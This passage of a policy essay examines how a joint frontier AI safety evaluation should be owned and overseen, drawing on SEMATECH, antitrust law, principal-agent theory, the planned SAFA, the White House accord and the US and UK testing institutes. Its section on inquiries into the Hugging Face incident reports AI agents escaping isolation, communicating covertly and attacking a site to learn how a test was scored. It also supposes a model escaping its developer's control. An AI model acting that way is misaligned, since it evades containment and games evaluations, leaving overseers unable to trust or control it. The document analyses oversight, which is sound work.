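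The members reduced this tension by choosing their shared problems carefully. They did not design products together. They first planned to develop complete manufacturing processes in the Austin factory, but a company's process is part of its competitive advantage. *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) describes how the consortium moved towards helping the suppliers of manufacturing equipment. All the members bought machines from these suppliers, so they could benefit from better ones without revealing much about their own chips. SEMATECH could also test a new machine once, instead of several members each testing it.

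Some companies were still unhappy. LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left in 1992 and 1993. T. J. Rodgers, who ran the smaller chip maker Cypress, argued that the government was subsidising his larger competitors.

SEMATECH also had no control over what members such as Intel and Motorola bought. It spent heavily to improve the machines that GCA, an American company, made for printing circuit patterns onto silicon. Too few customers ordered them, and GCA's owner closed the business in 1993.

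### What the Defense Department could demand

The law that authorised the grants capped public money at half of SEMATECH's costs. It required the consortium to have a charter that all its members accepted, to consult the department on an annual operating plan, and to have an independent auditor check how it spent the money. The law also let the department use the results on the same terms as a member, but barred it from passing them to anyone else for commercial use.

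Congress also influenced the work through the budget, setting aside $10 million of the 1993 grant for less polluting ways to make chips. These powers let the government question the consortium and steer some of its research, while the members kept control of the leadership and their own products. A government that pays half the cost of an AI safety project could ask for similar terms, although an audit of spending would not show whether the tests were any good.

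### The dispute over SEMATECH's results

American companies regained the largest share of the world chip market in 1993. In the same year SEMATECH announced that it could make chips with features 0.35 micrometres wide using only American equipment, which had been one of its main goals. Its supporters connected the two events.

Irwin and Klenow tested whether SEMATECH changed how much its members spent on research. Members should have spent more if the consortium mainly obliged them to do research that would also benefit their rivals, and less if it mainly saved them from repeating each other's work. They compared members with other American chip companies before and after 1987, and estimated that SEMATECH reduced its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year.

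That favours the second answer, but it doesn't show whether the members got the same results for less money or did less research. Irwin and Klenow point out that if sharing saved so much, the members had reason to pay for the consortium without a subsidy. SEMATECH's board did decide in 1994 to stop taking federal grants after 1996, and the consortium survived.

SEMATECH probably helped the equipment suppliers, but it is hard to say how much of the industry's recovery would have happened without it. A 1986 trade agreement had put pressure on Japan to stop selling chips below cost and to buy more foreign ones. Intel was doing very well from personal computers, and Korean companies were taking business from Japanese makers of memory chips. *Reversal of Fortune?* (Macher, Mowery and Hodges, 1998) credits a mixture of causes, including the American companies' move into more profitable products.

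### What rivals can safely tell each other

The main US competition statute, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They assess most joint research under the "rule of reason", weighing its effects on competition. The leader of a joint project needs to be careful because she hears from every rival, and companies can break the law by passing information through her as well as by sharing it directly.

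For the six-party evaluation, the risks might look roughly like this:

| What developers might share | Risk | A safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| A way to isolate test networks | Low | Publish it |
| A weakness that affects several models | Fairly low | Share the technical details, but no product plans |
| An unreleased model's test scores | Considerable | Give them only to the owner and the institutes |
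| Planned release dates | High | Each developer tells the owner alone |
| Prices or customers | High | Leave them out, since no test needs them |
| A promise that all will delay their releases | Very high | Each developer decides separately, unless the law authorises the agreement |

A safety purpose does not make the last of these legal. In 1978 a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by engineers before the US Supreme Court, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and judges could not reopen that decision.

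A joint project on AI monitoring could also tempt developers to delay an expensive safeguard, since each may be glad to hear that its rivals won't introduce it either. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of cooperating on pollution controls in order to delay them. It said they had agreed that none would install the equipment before the others. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge.

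SEMATECH had some protection under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress extended to joint production in 1993. The act requires courts to assess qualifying projects under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who successfully sues over the disclosed work can recover only their actual losses, instead of the triple damages normally available in antitrust cases.

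This protection is useful but limited. The government can still sue, and a court can stop the project. The acts also exclude exchanges about prices, costs or sales that the research does not reasonably need, as well as most agreements that restrict how members market their own products. Joint research on better test networks would probably qualify, but an agreement to hold back three models for a month probably would not. A 2004 amendment gave similar protection to organisations that develop standards, but not to the companies that take part in them.

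### Amodei's request for a waiver

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow the pace of AI together. He recognised that this could breach antitrust law and, as Hiscott and Hendrycks report, said that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for safety discussions. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, was suspicious of the idea.

A competition enforcer has reason to be wary of a shared slowdown, because it would save the leading developers a good deal of money and protect them from competition with one another. If the rules also applied to newcomers, they could help the leaders stay ahead. According to The Straits Times, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies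 writing them.

Amodei's worry was also reasonable. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI of illegally agreeing to make their products worse and to improve them more slowly. They suggest that the White House accord might serve as the waiver, because its signatories promise to meet regularly and set safety standards. That would be fairly weak protection, because the accord might discourage the government from suing, but a voluntary statement cannot repeal the Sherman Act or stop a private company from suing.

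The Defense Production Act is a firmer precedent. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under those agreements. The attorney general must first find that no approach less harmful to competition would work, and officials supervise the meetings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It is debatable whether AI testing would fit a law about national defence, but the procedure forces the parties to specify what they want to discuss, and Amodei's narrow waiver would need the same precision.

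The six parties may only need to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, but it would help the owner explain to nervous company lawyers why the project can go ahead.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already have a joint safety organisation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to advance safety research, identify good practice and work with governments and academics. In their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, they also promised a public library of technical solutions. DIGIT reported that the founders planned a charter, an executive board and an advisory board.

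Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* summarises the main conditions for membership. A company must develop and deploy frontier models as the Forum defines them, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint work. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, while xAI stayed out.

Chris Meserole, who had worked on AI policy at the Brookings Institution, became the Frontier Model Forum's first executive director in October 2023. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* also introduced a research fund of more than $10 million. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Forum.

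Meserole's job is therefore much more like a coordinator's than an owner's. The Forum can publish guidance, support research and help one company warn another, but its stated purposes don't include inspecting members or stopping releases. This limited role suits the Forum's work. SEMATECH also did best on problems that its members were happy to solve together, and agreeing on a shared way to describe security weaknesses is such a problem.

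### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted something stronger. Their plan grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, he wanted an industry-funded body, backed by the US government, to test models for dangerous abilities. Independent experts would hold a majority on its board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

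The chief executives disagreed on who should have final authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their proposals. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases immediately, like the one that regulates aviation. Hassabis preferred a standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries, and would use access to models and markets to make them comply.

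etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reports that a working group from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been meeting since July. The companies were therefore talking well before Amodei's essay, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also found. They first hoped to partner with the government. But a draft executive order lost momentum after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules, according to 李. The White House told the three companies to reach a consensus within the industry first.

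The companies provisionally called their own version the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Most of what is public about it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information in September. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that her publication had not verified the story. OpenAI has confirmed the joint work, so the general plan is more certain than the details.

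According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the working group had considered two former White House officials for chief executive: Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden. The former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached both Krishnan and Prabhakar, but 李 adds that some people on the list had not yet been formally contacted.

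The choice of these candidates suggests that the companies cared more about influence in Washington than SEMATECH's members, who chose an engineer. The possible scientific advisers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, know the technical subject well. But Barnes runs METR, which evaluates these companies' models, and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI, the federal testing centre. SAFA would need clear rules about when either should withdraw from a decision.

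SAFA would define what developers' voluntary safety promises mean in practice, in addition to its work on outside testing, incident reports and auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and wanted SAFA to run extra evaluations. If both ran tests, a developer might pass one and fail the other, and the plan did not say which result would count.

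Meta and many developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. SAFA might still apply its standards to them once their models became capable enough. Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should make its own products safe. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to new competitors, and one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much. Leaving Meta out would weaken any joint delay, because customers could turn to Meta while the others waited.

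SAFA is best treated as a plan. A news aggregator claimed in October that it had launched, but neither the three companies nor any major news outlet appears to have confirmed this. It had no publicly confirmed leader, and Stan reports that the plan did not specify SAFA's enforcement powers.

Those powers matter because the comparison with FINRA is limited. Most American brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA by law, so they cannot simply leave when it disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. This supervision also gives FINRA some protection from antitrust claims. SAFA, at least as The Information described it, would begin without any of this. A developer it expelled could keep selling its models. If SAFA and its members agreed to shut a developer out of the market, that developer could sue them.

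### When the leader may have to delay a product

SEMATECH's members could all benefit at once from a better chipmaking machine. The leader of a shared safety project, however, may find a serious fault in one member's model two weeks before its launch. Delaying the launch would hurt that member and help its rivals, so the rivals' judgement about the fault is as suspect as the member's own.

Suppose releasing the faulty model would cost each of the three developers $30 million in lost public trust, while a delay would cost its developer $50 million in sales, of which each rival would pick up $20 million. The developer would prefer to release it, losing $30 million instead of $50 million. The rivals would vote for a delay, but they would do the same if the model had no fault, since they would still gain $20 million each. A board made up of the three companies could therefore correctly delay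 a faulty model, but because the rivals gain sales from any delay, it would delay a sound model too.

Noyce's kind of authority would not help much here. Respect from fellow executives persuaded companies to lend engineers, but it would be unlikely to persuade one to give up $50 million. The person who decides on a delay needs to be independent of all the developers and to have legal power that they cannot take away when they dislike a decision. A majority-independent board would provide some of that independence, but only a government can provide the legal power, which is the strength of Amodei's proposal for a federal agency.

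The same difficulty affects voluntary limits on training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed certain levels of capability until researchers can understand and monitor AI better. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* explains that he would rely partly on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Somebody would have to check each company's figures and decide when to lift the limit. The companies would also be agreeing to restrict what they develop, as the lawsuit alleges four of them have done.

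SEMATECH's methods are still useful for much of the work. Developers could lend engineers to build secure test environments, agree on a format for reporting incidents, and share the cost of monitoring tools. They could also copy the membership fee, with a cap so that the largest company does not pay most of the budget and expect to control it. These tasks are similar to improving manufacturing equipment, because one company's progress does not require another to wait.

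For the six-party evaluation, this is another reason to give the owner power over the tests and leave releases to the developers. But under the rule that a stopped test restarts only when everyone agrees, two developers could hold up a rival's model by refusing consent. The letter of appointment should therefore leave the decision to restart only to the owner, the two institutes, the contractor and the model's developer. Each developer should also receive its own results privately before the joint report appears.

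If the owner finds a fault that makes a release dangerous, she can tell the developer's board and both institutes and describe it in the report, but she cannot stop the release herself. The parties could at least require the developer to answer her in writing before the release, so that its directors would have to explain later why they went ahead.

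## Whom the owner answers to

An owner who can demand a written answer from a developer is also accountable to others. In the six-party evaluation, she acts for all six organisations, and each can reasonably ask what she is doing on its behalf. A developer wants the tests finished before its launch, while an institute would rather wait for a more realistic test. If she answers to each organisation separately, she could spend much of her time explaining her work and still not know what would count as doing it well.

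### One agent with several principals

In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) model several principals who each offer rewards to the same agent without coordinating. They find that the combined rewards induce the agent's behaviour at the lowest possible cost, but that the principals would generally have chosen different behaviour if they had decided together.

Avinash Dixit applied the idea to government, where an agency may answer to ministers, legislators, courts and interest groups at once. In *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (1997), he argued that an agent with n separate principals has very roughly 1/n of the incentive that a single principal would provide.

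Suppose an institute values each extra unit of thoroughness at £100, and a developer values each extra unit of speed the same. They should offer the owner less than £100 per unit, because results depend partly on luck and she will want a higher salary if that makes her income unpredictable. Say the best reward would be £50 per unit of either thoroughness or speed if the two organisations set her pay together.

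If the developer and the institute set the owner's pay separately, the developer has two reasons to penalise thoroughness. Thorough testing can take time she would otherwise spend speeding up the work. The penalty also cancels part of the institute's bonus, which makes her income steadier, so she will accept a lower salary from the developer. The institute has the same reasons to penalise speed. In Dixit's model, each offers £67 for an extra unit of its own aim and deducts £33 for an extra unit of the other's, so the owner gains only about £33 from either.

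More generally, let V be the value of a unit to the principal that wants it, and let R measure the cost of exposing the owner to luck. A single body representing everyone would offer her V/(1 + R) for each aim. With n principals and n aims, she is left with V/(1 + nR) for each. The example uses V = £100 and R = 1, so a single body would offer £50. With six principals, each offers £85.71 for its own aim, but the other five each take away £14.29, so she keeps £14.29. Effort rises in proportion to reward in this model, so she works less than a third as hard as she would for a single body.

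The owner of a safety test is likely to be rewarded with promotion, a good reference or another contract, and the penalties are complaints to her employer. If the developer complains whenever a check causes a delay and the institute complains whenever she skips one, she will probably learn to do whatever attracts the fewest complaints.

A weak incentive is sometimes safer. It is easier to count completed tests than to measure how carefully someone isolated the network, so a strong reward for results could make the owner careless. Having several principals also protects her from any one of them, since a developer that controlled her alone could tell her to hurry. The parties therefore need to coordinate their demands without giving one member sole control over her.

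### One forum, ranked aims and a route for disputes

The most direct remedy is to make the principals settle their differences before involving the owner. The six parties could give a joint board the sole right to instruct her and judge the overall result. In the example, this would bring the incentive back to £50. The parties would still disagree, but they would have to do so within the board. Their representatives would need the power to commit their organisations on the spot, as the ministers on the British vaccine panel did.

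Alternatively, Dixit suggests letting each principal reward only the aim it cares about. This also restores the £50 in the example if the two aims don't compete for the owner's time. A developer could then comment on how well she protected its model's secrets, but not on how long she spent testing a rival's model.

She also needs to know which aim comes first. If her letter asks for safety, sound results and punctuality without ranking them, she has to guess what to do if the network check fails on the last day. If the letter ranks them in that order, she can miss the deadline and point to the ranking when someone complains. But a strict ranking can be absurd, because every test carries some risk and the safest choice is never to run one. It would be better for the letter to set a minimum standard for safety, such as no run without a verified network check, and let her pursue the other two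 aims once she has met it.

Some conflicts will still arise during the work. For example, one institute might ask the owner to repeat a set of runs while the other asks her to move on. She could send the question to one named person in each organisation, with a deadline of noon the next day, and continue with the agreed plan until then. If they don't settle it in time, she decides and records why. An order to stop a run should never wait for this procedure.

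### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call super intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

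The task force therefore has a named leader and a short reporting line to the top, much like the Covid vaccine programmes. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to do its work. Its report should be due around 12 February 2027.

Clayton divided much of the work among his three colleagues, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael leads on incident reporting and response, Kupor on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson on law enforcement and responsibility, so it is fairly easy to tell whom to question about each part. Michael's job includes working out how AI developers should warn the government about breaches and hacks, so by February someone could ask him whether a developer whose model had escaped would know whom to call.

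It is less clear who will judge the force as a whole. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays *Wall Street Journal* reporting, lists Wiles among the members, so she would help to produce the report and then receive it. David Sacks, an outside participant, is to lead a study of AI risks, some of which grew while he was Trump's AI adviser, a post he held until earlier in 2026. Condoleezza Rice, another outside participant, was on the shortlist to chair the developers' planned standards authority.

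The force also has several aims, since its report must cover risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its leaders do seem to have ranked two broader aims, putting American leadership in AI ahead of caution. Clayton argued that "the risk of not being first is high" because a lead would help the United States deal with threats from adversaries. Kupor made a similar point in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, and added that other countries would not stop if America slowed down.

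On this view, leading the race reduces risk, so the two aims rarely conflict. This is plausible if the main danger is a hostile country with better AI, but less helpful if the danger is an American model that its own developer cannot control, because finishing first would only bring that danger sooner. An official who learned of such a model would need to know whether the ranking still applied.

Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. Its power comes from its members' other jobs, as an SRO's often does. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, and Ferguson can bring a case as head of the FTC, but only under existing laws. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the White House's account of the first meeting indicated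 that the members had not discussed any new laws.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, criticised the force for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. The charter allows the government to extend the force's work or move it to an agency. It also proposes considering a legal requirement for developers to report breaches. A temporary body can reasonably recommend this, but someone else would have to carry it out, and the force may have closed before anyone can judge whether the requirement worked.

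Clayton's other duties are a more immediate concern. A White House official told MeriTalk on 23 November that Clayton would also serve as acting national cyber director, replacing Sean Cairncross (*Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*). The two men had been leading the working group on the White House accord, so Clayton now appears to hold both of their posts. This makes it clearer who answers for the group's work. But he also oversees the American intelligence agencies, and the British guidance normally calls for even a part-time SRO to spend half their time on a major project in its early stages.

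### CAISSI between two departments

The federal testing centre, CAISSI, has had the opposite problem of too few leaders and too many possible superiors. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman would become acting head while continuing to run NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

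On paper, Raman answers to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. But a Commerce official told The Information that around April Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Cairncross. In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to report to them.

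Two former officials described a looser arrangement in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), saying the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. All these accounts rely on anonymous sources. If the accounts are right, a tester with a worrying result in October might have had to decide whether to first tell Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios or Cairncross, who lost his post in November.

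Some critics worry that the centre will lose its independence. A White House that wants American companies to stay ahead could ask the centre to soften or keep private a report that a leading American model is dangerous. The centre had already stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. That was before the planned move in October but after Lutnick's reported invitation, so the timing does not show whether the White House played any part in stopping publication.

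Others think the centre could gain influence. Better access to the president's advisers might also increase its small budget. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the planned move. The centre's findings contribute to the government's testing of advanced models before release, so a report delayed at the Commerce Department could reach decision-makers too late to be useful.

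Both sides could be right, since the centre might have more influence over decisions in private and less freedom to criticise them in public. Kate Bingham's reporting line to the prime minister helped her partly because other officials knew about it. An informal line has little of this advantage and makes it hard for Congress to find out who saw a result or who decided to withhold it.

The government could keep most of the benefit by putting the arrangement in writing. For example, the centre could give the White House its results first, while a permanent director decided what to publish within a fixed period. Classified details and software weaknesses that a developer had not yet fixed would have to stay private, but the director could still disclose that a test had taken place and who received the findings.

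### The White House accord: companies that answer to themselves

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord of 29 September as a move away from that approach and towards what the president called "self-policing". The accord calls for companies to monitor themselves at several levels, with each level checking the one below.

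The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each signed for a company, and the accord makes none of them personally accountable for a particular commitment. The dates in the table come from a 3 December meeting, reported by CNA (2026), between the companies and members of the Super Intelligence Force. The commitments appear in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

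| Commitment | Due | Who answers for it | Who judges it | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on the models | Process announced by 31 December 2026, minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | The company, with no named person | The internal team and the external auditor | The company is to fix the problem |
| An internal team to check the controls | 31 December 2026 | The company, with no named team leader | The board committee | Nothing specified |
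| An external auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 | A firm that the company hires | The board committee | Nothing specified |
| An independent board committee | The companies "will aim" for a meeting by 31 January 2027 | Directors whom the company designates | Nobody outside the company | Nothing specified |
| Regular meetings between companies on standards | No date | The companies jointly | Nobody | Nothing specified |

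This structure is sensible for finding faults inside one company. If an engineer leaves a model connected to the internet, the internal team may notice. If the team has become careless, the auditor may notice that, and she can report it to the board committee as well as to the managers whose work she is criticising.

But the chain ends with the committee, which reviews its own company's compliance in January. Directors usually owe their duties to the company, even when they are independent of its managers. They have good reason to prevent an expensive scandal, but less reason to delay a profitable model because of a risk that would fall mostly on people outside the company. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings, so outsiders may never learn that the committee rejected a warning.

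The companies can also choose very different auditors. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not set a common auditor or a single way to test models. One company's auditor might run its own attacks on a model, while the other's only checks that the company has a policy against such attacks. Both companies could then announce that they had passed an independent audit.

Kupor has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government keeps the power to verify and enforce compliance. The government would then be the outside forum that the accord lacks. Clayton has pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he used to run, as a model for managing risk. Listed companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, but the SEC can punish a company for false accounts and an auditor for approving them.

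Trump described the accord as morally binding, and it created no new legal requirements. The FTC might still be able to act against a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, because American law already bans deceiving consumers. A company that admitted missing the deadline would be much harder to pursue. It would probably face only embarrassment, and even that depends on someone outside the company knowing the date and checking whether the company met it.

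The December dates help with that. A month earlier, the Associated Press had reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord. Clayton's working group could now publish a list of the six companies at the start of January, naming each company's auditor and the leader of its internal team. It would need no new powers to do this, and a company would find it difficult to explain a blank entry.

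### Evaluators inside the developers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. The six METR researchers with employee-level access at Anthropic are an early example. Such an evaluator can ask an engineer about a strange result the same afternoon, rather than discover it months later in selected transcripts.

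An embedded evaluator answers to at least two parties. Her own organisation employs her and expects honest findings, but the developer controls her access to the building and the models. She may also become friendly with the engineers, or hope to work for the developer later. METR's right to publish its findings on incidents protects it from some of this pressure.

The developer can also end the relationship. The Associated Press points out that the companies can limit evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a critical report may soften its criticism. A fixed term would help, as would a rule that the developer must publicly explain any decision to remove an evaluator early. The evaluator's pay should not depend on renewal.

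Embedded evaluators could supply the external assessment that the accord requires, but the company would still choose them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, questions what role government testing has left if companies set up their own evaluation systems and hire their own outside evaluators. Government testers could reasonably check a sample of the private evaluators' work, or test for dangers that require classified knowledge to assess. CAISSI would need a clear mission and a director to do either.

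### The Hugging Face inquiries

Outsiders can help explain an incident, as they did after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published reports on the attack alongside OpenAI's own. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

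Hugging Face could have traced much of the attack from its own servers, but it could not have learned from them why the agents did it. To find that out, METR had to examine the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI held. The inquiries therefore needed OpenAI's cooperation, whoever first suggested them. A less willing developer could have refused, or provided only the records that supported its own account.

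Neither METR nor Redwood could make OpenAI act on the findings. The inquiries were still useful because OpenAI's customers, Congress and rival developers could all read the findings. The inquiries would have been stronger if OpenAI had agreed before the attack that its board would respond to each recommendation by a set date.

The six parties could put such an agreement in the owner's letter of appointment. The agreement would name an investigator who works for none of them, give her access to every party's logs within a day of an incident, and require each party to reply publicly to her recommendations. The owner should not choose the investigator or edit the report, since the inquiry would cover the owner's decisions. The investigator would report to the joint board and to the victim at the same time.

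### Britain's line to the prime minister

The British government has tried to keep AI safety advice close to the prime minister since 2023. It modelled its Frontier AI Taskforce partly on the Vaccine Taskforce. The chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, came from outside government and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Later that year the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), within the technology department.

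A department gives the institute a permanent home and a minister who can answer for it in Parliament. Kanishka Narayan became the department's minister for AI and online safety in September 2025. But a junior minister cannot give orders to the Home Office or the Treasury, so a warning that affected several departments would have to go to someone more senior.

Around the end of November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair himself. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes its purpose as unlocking the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. The announcement does not rank these two aims, but Burnham can do so in a particular case, and a Cabinet committee's decision normally binds every minister. The committee is therefore a clear place to send the institute's warnings if departments disagree about what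 to do.

The institute also has to satisfy AI developers and other countries, because Burnham has offered them its expertise. Burnham has also asked it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Developers might become less willing to provide their models if they thought the institute was mainly helping the prime minister negotiate rules for them. An official who received urgent requests for the G20 paper and a model test on the same day would need to know which came first.

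The committee will have other work too. Burnham made his announcement soon after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he suspected AI tools had made possible. He ordered an urgent investigation into the cause, asked the department to take forward an expert-led review of the lessons, and asked the Cabinet Secretary to commission a review of every department's defences. Separating these tasks is reasonable, but if all three reveal the same weakness, someone still has to make sure a department repairs it. The committee could assign that duty to one minister and ask for a completion date.

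Burnham handled the institute's advice more openly than the White House has handled CAISSI's. The institute had written to him about the growing risks, and he asked it to publish the letter. He announced the committee while answering questions from the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who scrutinise the prime minister, so Parliament could compare his plans with the institute's warning.

But the letter became public because Burnham wanted it to, as it supported his call for international action. A future prime minister might not publish a letter that criticised government policy. The institute could be given a standing right to publish its main findings after a short delay without the prime minister's permission, except for classified information and unrepaired weaknesses.

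## Does naming one owner improve results?

Case histories cannot show whether naming one owner improves results, because nobody knows how Britain's vaccine programme would have gone under a committee instead of one person. Comparing many projects would be more convincing, but no published study seems to compare joint projects with a named owner to similar ones without one. The closest evidence covers central coordination in public services, AI tasks that governments assigned to particular agencies, and aircraft that several military services bought together.

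### Central coordination in mental health care

People with severe mental illness often need medication, housing and help with money from separate agencies that cannot give each other orders. In *A Preliminary Theory of Interorganizational Network Effectiveness* (1995), Provan and Milward compared networks of such agencies in Akron, Albuquerque, Providence and Tucson. They judged each network by asking samples of clients, their families and their case managers how the clients were doing. Providence, where one agency provided much of the care and coordinated the rest, did best. Having many direct links among agencies was not by itself associated with better results.

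Provan and Milward also linked good results to direct control by an outside funder, stability and ample resources. Because they compared only four cities, it is impossible to tell how much central coordination contributed apart from these other three factors. Raab's *Heading towards a Network Theory of Effectiveness* describes a replication that added four Dutch networks and confirmed all four links, but eight networks are still very few.

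Raab, Mannak and Cambré (2015) studied a larger sample, 39 Dutch crime prevention networks, in *Combining structure, governance, and context*. The effective networks were centrally integrated and had generally existed for at least three years, but they also had either ample resources or a separate coordinating body. A ten-week AI evaluation would be too short to meet the three-year condition.

Other research suggests that networks can do well without a strong centre. *Network Effectiveness in Context* identifies three combinations of conditions that went with higher student achievement in education networks, and two of them include decentralised governance. One of those two occurred in larger networks with less money, where Provan and Kenis's theory implies that central leadership is most needed. *Exploring the Determinants of Network Effectiveness*, which covers 22 neighbourhood networks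 in Beijing, also finds that different combinations of conditions can work equally well.

*Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (Ansell and Gash, 2008) reviews 137 cases of public agencies making decisions jointly with outside groups. It concludes that leadership matters, particularly when the parties distrust each other or have very unequal power. But the leader it describes mostly brings the parties together and keeps them involved, as a coordinator would.

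The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, came closer to running an experiment. In 1986 it began a five-year programme in nine US cities that were each to create a central mental health authority. Shore and Cohen acknowledge in *Introduction* that research data did not support the idea when the programme started. Lehman, Postrado and colleagues (1994), in *Continuity of Care and Client Outcomes in the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation*, examined the programme's effect on services and clients in several of the cities, including Baltimore, Cincinnati and Columbus. Continuity of care improved, but it was unclear whether clients' lives did, and Provan and Milward regarded the programme's evidence as inconclusive.

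A central authority can make sure a client keeps the same case manager, but the client will not recover faster if the treatment is poor. Similarly, the owner of an AI evaluation might deliver an orderly report on time that still misses a dangerous ability. All of this research concerns central organisations, so it provides only indirect evidence about naming one person as owner.

### Counting finished AI tasks

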